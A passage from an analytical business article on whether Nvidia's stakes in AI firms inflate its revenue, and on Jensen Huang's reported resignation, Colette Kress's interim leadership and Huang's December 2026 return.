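The problem is easy to exaggerate. Bloomberg Law's $70 billion for the year to January 2026 includes $40.6 billion of "marketable securities", much of which was probably bonds. In the first half of that year, Nvidia spent $14.1 billion on debt securities and only $1.2 billion on shares. Its spending on shares has since grown to $42.4 billion in the six months to July 2026, but that still equals only 24% of its revenue. Even if all of that money had been spent on Nvidia's chips, customers would have paid for the rest with money from elsewhere.

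That comparison leaves out borrowing. A stake or guarantee from Nvidia can persuade lenders to put in much more than Nvidia does, as the Ohio guarantees are meant to do. The sales that depend on Nvidia's support could therefore exceed its own spending.

Kress's remark about free cash flow reasonably addresses whether Nvidia can afford its investments, but not the concern about circular revenue. The company's statement that demand now comes from many labs and startups addresses that concern more directly, though it would be more convincing if Nvidia published how much revenue comes from companies in which it holds shares or whose leases it guarantees.

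The criticism applies much less to the three deals because most of the money does not return to Nvidia as orders. It goes mainly to the startups' shareholders and employees, who don't have to spend it on GPUs.

There are two small exceptions. Poolside could use Nvidia's $1 billion investment to rent Nvidia chips, and any money Nvidia puts into the remaining Groq could help pay for LPX racks. Both are investments made alongside the licences, so they belong with Nvidia's equity stakes. The more serious questions about the licence fees and the Hugging Face price are whether Nvidia paid too much and whether the deals weaken competition.

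### Huang's resignation and return

Jensen Huang, who negotiated the Hugging Face purchase, resigned ten weeks after signing it. The board accepted his resignation on 11 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Founder Jensen Huang Resigns as President, CEO and Board Member* (2026). Nvidia announced the next day that he had left as president, chief executive and director with immediate effect, but gave no reason.

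News reports linked his departure to his personal relationships. The New York Times had reported about two weeks earlier on an affair with a Chinese businesswoman who worked for one of Nvidia's customers, according to Steele (2026), in *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid mounting scandals*. US officials reportedly believed that she was a spy, and on 8 November the board said it would investigate the relationship, as Martin (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader*, recounted. Reports of a second affair, with an Nvidia executive, followed. None of the reports connected the resignation with the three deals.

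Kress became interim chief executive and remained finance chief. Harvey Jones, a former chief executive of the chip-design software company Synopsys, became the first chair of Nvidia's board, which began looking for a permanent successor. Wheatley and Euronews' *Nvidia beats forecasts and rules out Huang’s return as CEO* (2026) both reported that Jones told analysts on 17 November that the board did not intend to bring Huang back. Huang returned as chief executive on 1 December.

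Nvidia's shares fell by more than 36% in the month before the November results, but Kress told analysts that it was "business as usual" and raised the forecast for revenue growth in the year to January 2028 from 70% to 75%.

She also kept the Hugging Face deal. Nvidia listed the agreement, which is meant to expand the platform and make AI more open, among its highlights for the quarter. Huang's return makes a change of mind less likely, since he agreed the price and made the promises about neutrality himself.

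Nvidia has been less clear about further deals. When it announced Huang's departure, it promised that operations, customer commitments and product plans would continue uninterrupted, but it did not mention acquisitions. It is already committed to buying more stakes, whoever runs the company. Another licence-and-hire deal or large purchase would require a new decision, made while the Justice Department is still examining the Groq and Hugging Face deals.
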